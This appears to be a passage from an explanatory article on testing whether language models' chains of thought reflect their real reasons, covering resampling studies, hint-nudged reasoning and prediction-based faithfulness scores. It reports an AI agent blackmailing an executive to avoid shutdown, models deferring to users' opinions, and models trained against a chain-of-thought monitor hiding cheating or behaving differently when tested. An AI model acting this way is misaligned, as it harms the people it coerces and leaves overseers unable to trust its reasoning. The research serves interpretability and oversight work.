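Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied resampling to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten hard mathematical problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, took one right and one wrong chain for each, and drew 100 continuations per sentence. They counted only continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with a different idea, and defined the importance of sentence S as a Kullback-Leibler divergence:

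importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ].

In the invented example, the importance is 0.06 nats for the 40 runs with a different next sentence and 0.38 nats for the 15 runs without urgency.

When measured by resampling, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an answer, picks out the calculations instead. Both results can be right. Once the model has a plan, it performs the calculation in nearly every continuation, so resampling from that point changes little. A step can therefore get a low score even when the answer depends on it.

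### Ideas that come back

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses ideas that return after the sentence expressing them is deleted. The method removes a sentence, resamples, and finds the most similar sentence in the new text. If the match is close enough, it resamples again from there. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its idea survives. The paper then measures the sentence's importance using only runs in which the idea never reappears.

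The researchers tested this on a scenario in which an AI agent is about to be shut down and learns from company emails that the executive in charge is having an affair. They took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and drew 100 continuations per sentence. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Eliminating them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003), while sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

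The statements about survival therefore look more like justifications than causes. But self-preservation could still be a motive, because the emails about the shutdown remained in the prompt, and a model could respond to them without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding, and note that a test on text can miss what happens inside the model.

The effect of replacing a sentence also depends on where the replacement comes from. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten doubts or ethical objections into the model's chains of thought, the blackmail rate changed little. Similar sentences that the model itself produced at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. A handwritten edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the idea behind it doesn't matter.

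Macar and colleagues also traced how an unmentioned hint affects a chain of thought. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the opening of each chain into a prompt without the hint, drew 100 continuations, and repeated this with longer openings. The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. With a hint, the model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less often. They call this "nudged reasoning", and a reader who checks such a chain for a false sentence may not find one.

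Résumé screening showed a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B judged identical résumés under different names. On average, differences in the kinds of sentence in its chains of thought accounted for 77.5% of the gap between its decisions on Black women and White men, but the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

Reading a chain of thought carefully cannot replace resampling it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) drew 50 continuations at every step of chains from small Qwen3 models. In one chain, two sentences began "Alternatively, maybe" and questioned the model's own work. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance that the model would reach its eventual answer from about 52% to 94%. For one of the models, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed that chance by more than 10 percentage points.

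Du and colleagues then trained other models to find these consequential steps from the text. In chains with a right answer, only 8% to 16% of the steps these models ranked highest were consequential, whereas a perfect judge could have reached about 72%. The models did much better on chains with a wrong answer, perhaps because the decisive step there is often just the statement of the answer.

When Du and colleagues added a cue to 100 moral questions, the share of chains of thought with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. This suggests that the cue often determined the answer before the chain began.

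### Predicting what the model will do next

A faithful explanation should help people predict the model's behaviour in slightly different cases. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered that a BLT sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said it is not hard to find. On yes-or-no questions, predictions based on the explanations were right only about 80% of the time, and explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to better predictions.

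Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into a score. A second model predicts the first model's answer to a changed question, once with the explanation and once without it:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of the possible 20 points, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The changed questions described other cases from the same data that differed from the original in at most two features. The gain was between 11% and 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide.

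Most of that information doesn't require self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced GPT-5 models' own explanations with ones written for the same answers by other companies' models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. For the other model families, the difference was 1.7 to 3 points.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

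Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the prediction test as a training signal. The model answers a question with and without a cue, such as the user's opinion. An observer model reads the chain of thought written with the cue and predicts the model's answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain to state the cue's influence, in up to ten attempts. Training then raises the probability of chains that lead to correct predictions and lowers the probability of misleading ones.

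After this training, on a set of logic questions, the observer detected 87% of the cases in which a cue had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its chain of thought but presented the answer as its own moral judgement. After training, it still deferred to the user, but did so openly. It reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's perspective.

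The gains were narrow. On more general changes to the questions, such as asking about a different object, the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. In a test with a Qwen model, a combined score for detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts also found that training on cues did not improve results on the more general changes, or vice versa. The models may have learned to report one kind of influence rather than influences in general.

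### When many chains give the same motive

Suppose the engineer draws 20 chains that end in a rollback, and 17 of them mention urgency. Wrong chains can agree about motives even more easily than about a website, because the prompt or training may lead the model to write the same justification every time. The engineer can conclude that the model regularly writes about urgency in this situation, which makes urgency a candidate explanation worth testing. The real cause may appear in few chains or none, as the hints did.

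To test each candidate explanation, the engineer uses it to predict what will happen when the prompt changes. *Position* (2026) proposes changing the factors that the chain of thought named as decisive. The engineer should also change factors that no chain named, such as the line "Resolve incidents without waiting for approval" in the model's standing instructions. In this invented test, the engineer writes down both predictions before running each prompt 20 times.

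| Changed prompt | Predicted rollbacks if urgency is the cause | Predicted rollbacks if the instruction is the cause | Observed rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site is a test copy with no visitors | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| The instruction is missing | 80% | 20% | 15% |

Predictions based on urgency are off by 60 points on average, and predictions based on the instruction are off by 5. The instruction is the better explanation, although no chain of thought mentioned it. So the drop to 40% in the resampling test was probably a selection effect, in which the model left out urgency when it was already going to ask for permission.

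The average miss is a cruder score than a likelihood, but safer here. If the engineer treated the predictions as exact probabilities, Bayes' rule would give odds of more than 10^14 to 1 in favour of the instruction, which is absurd for guessed percentages. Repeated runs also matter because the model's behaviour varies. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

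The same approach would test self-preservation in the blackmail scenario more directly than deleting sentences does. The researchers could leave the affair in the emails but cancel the shutdown. If blackmail nearly stopped, the threat of shutdown would be a likely cause. If it continued at the same rate, another motive would have to explain it, even if many chains of thought mentioned survival.

A model that hides its reasons is a harder case. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models trained against a monitor of their chains of thought learned to write harmless-looking chains while still cheating. Changed prompts can expose some of this because they test what the model does rather than what it says, but a model that recognises a test may act differently. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models recognised tests, and they leave open whether results from harmless settings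 apply to models with something to hide. An overseer should therefore make the changed prompts look like ordinary work and include situations where the suspected hidden motive and the stated one would lead to different actions.
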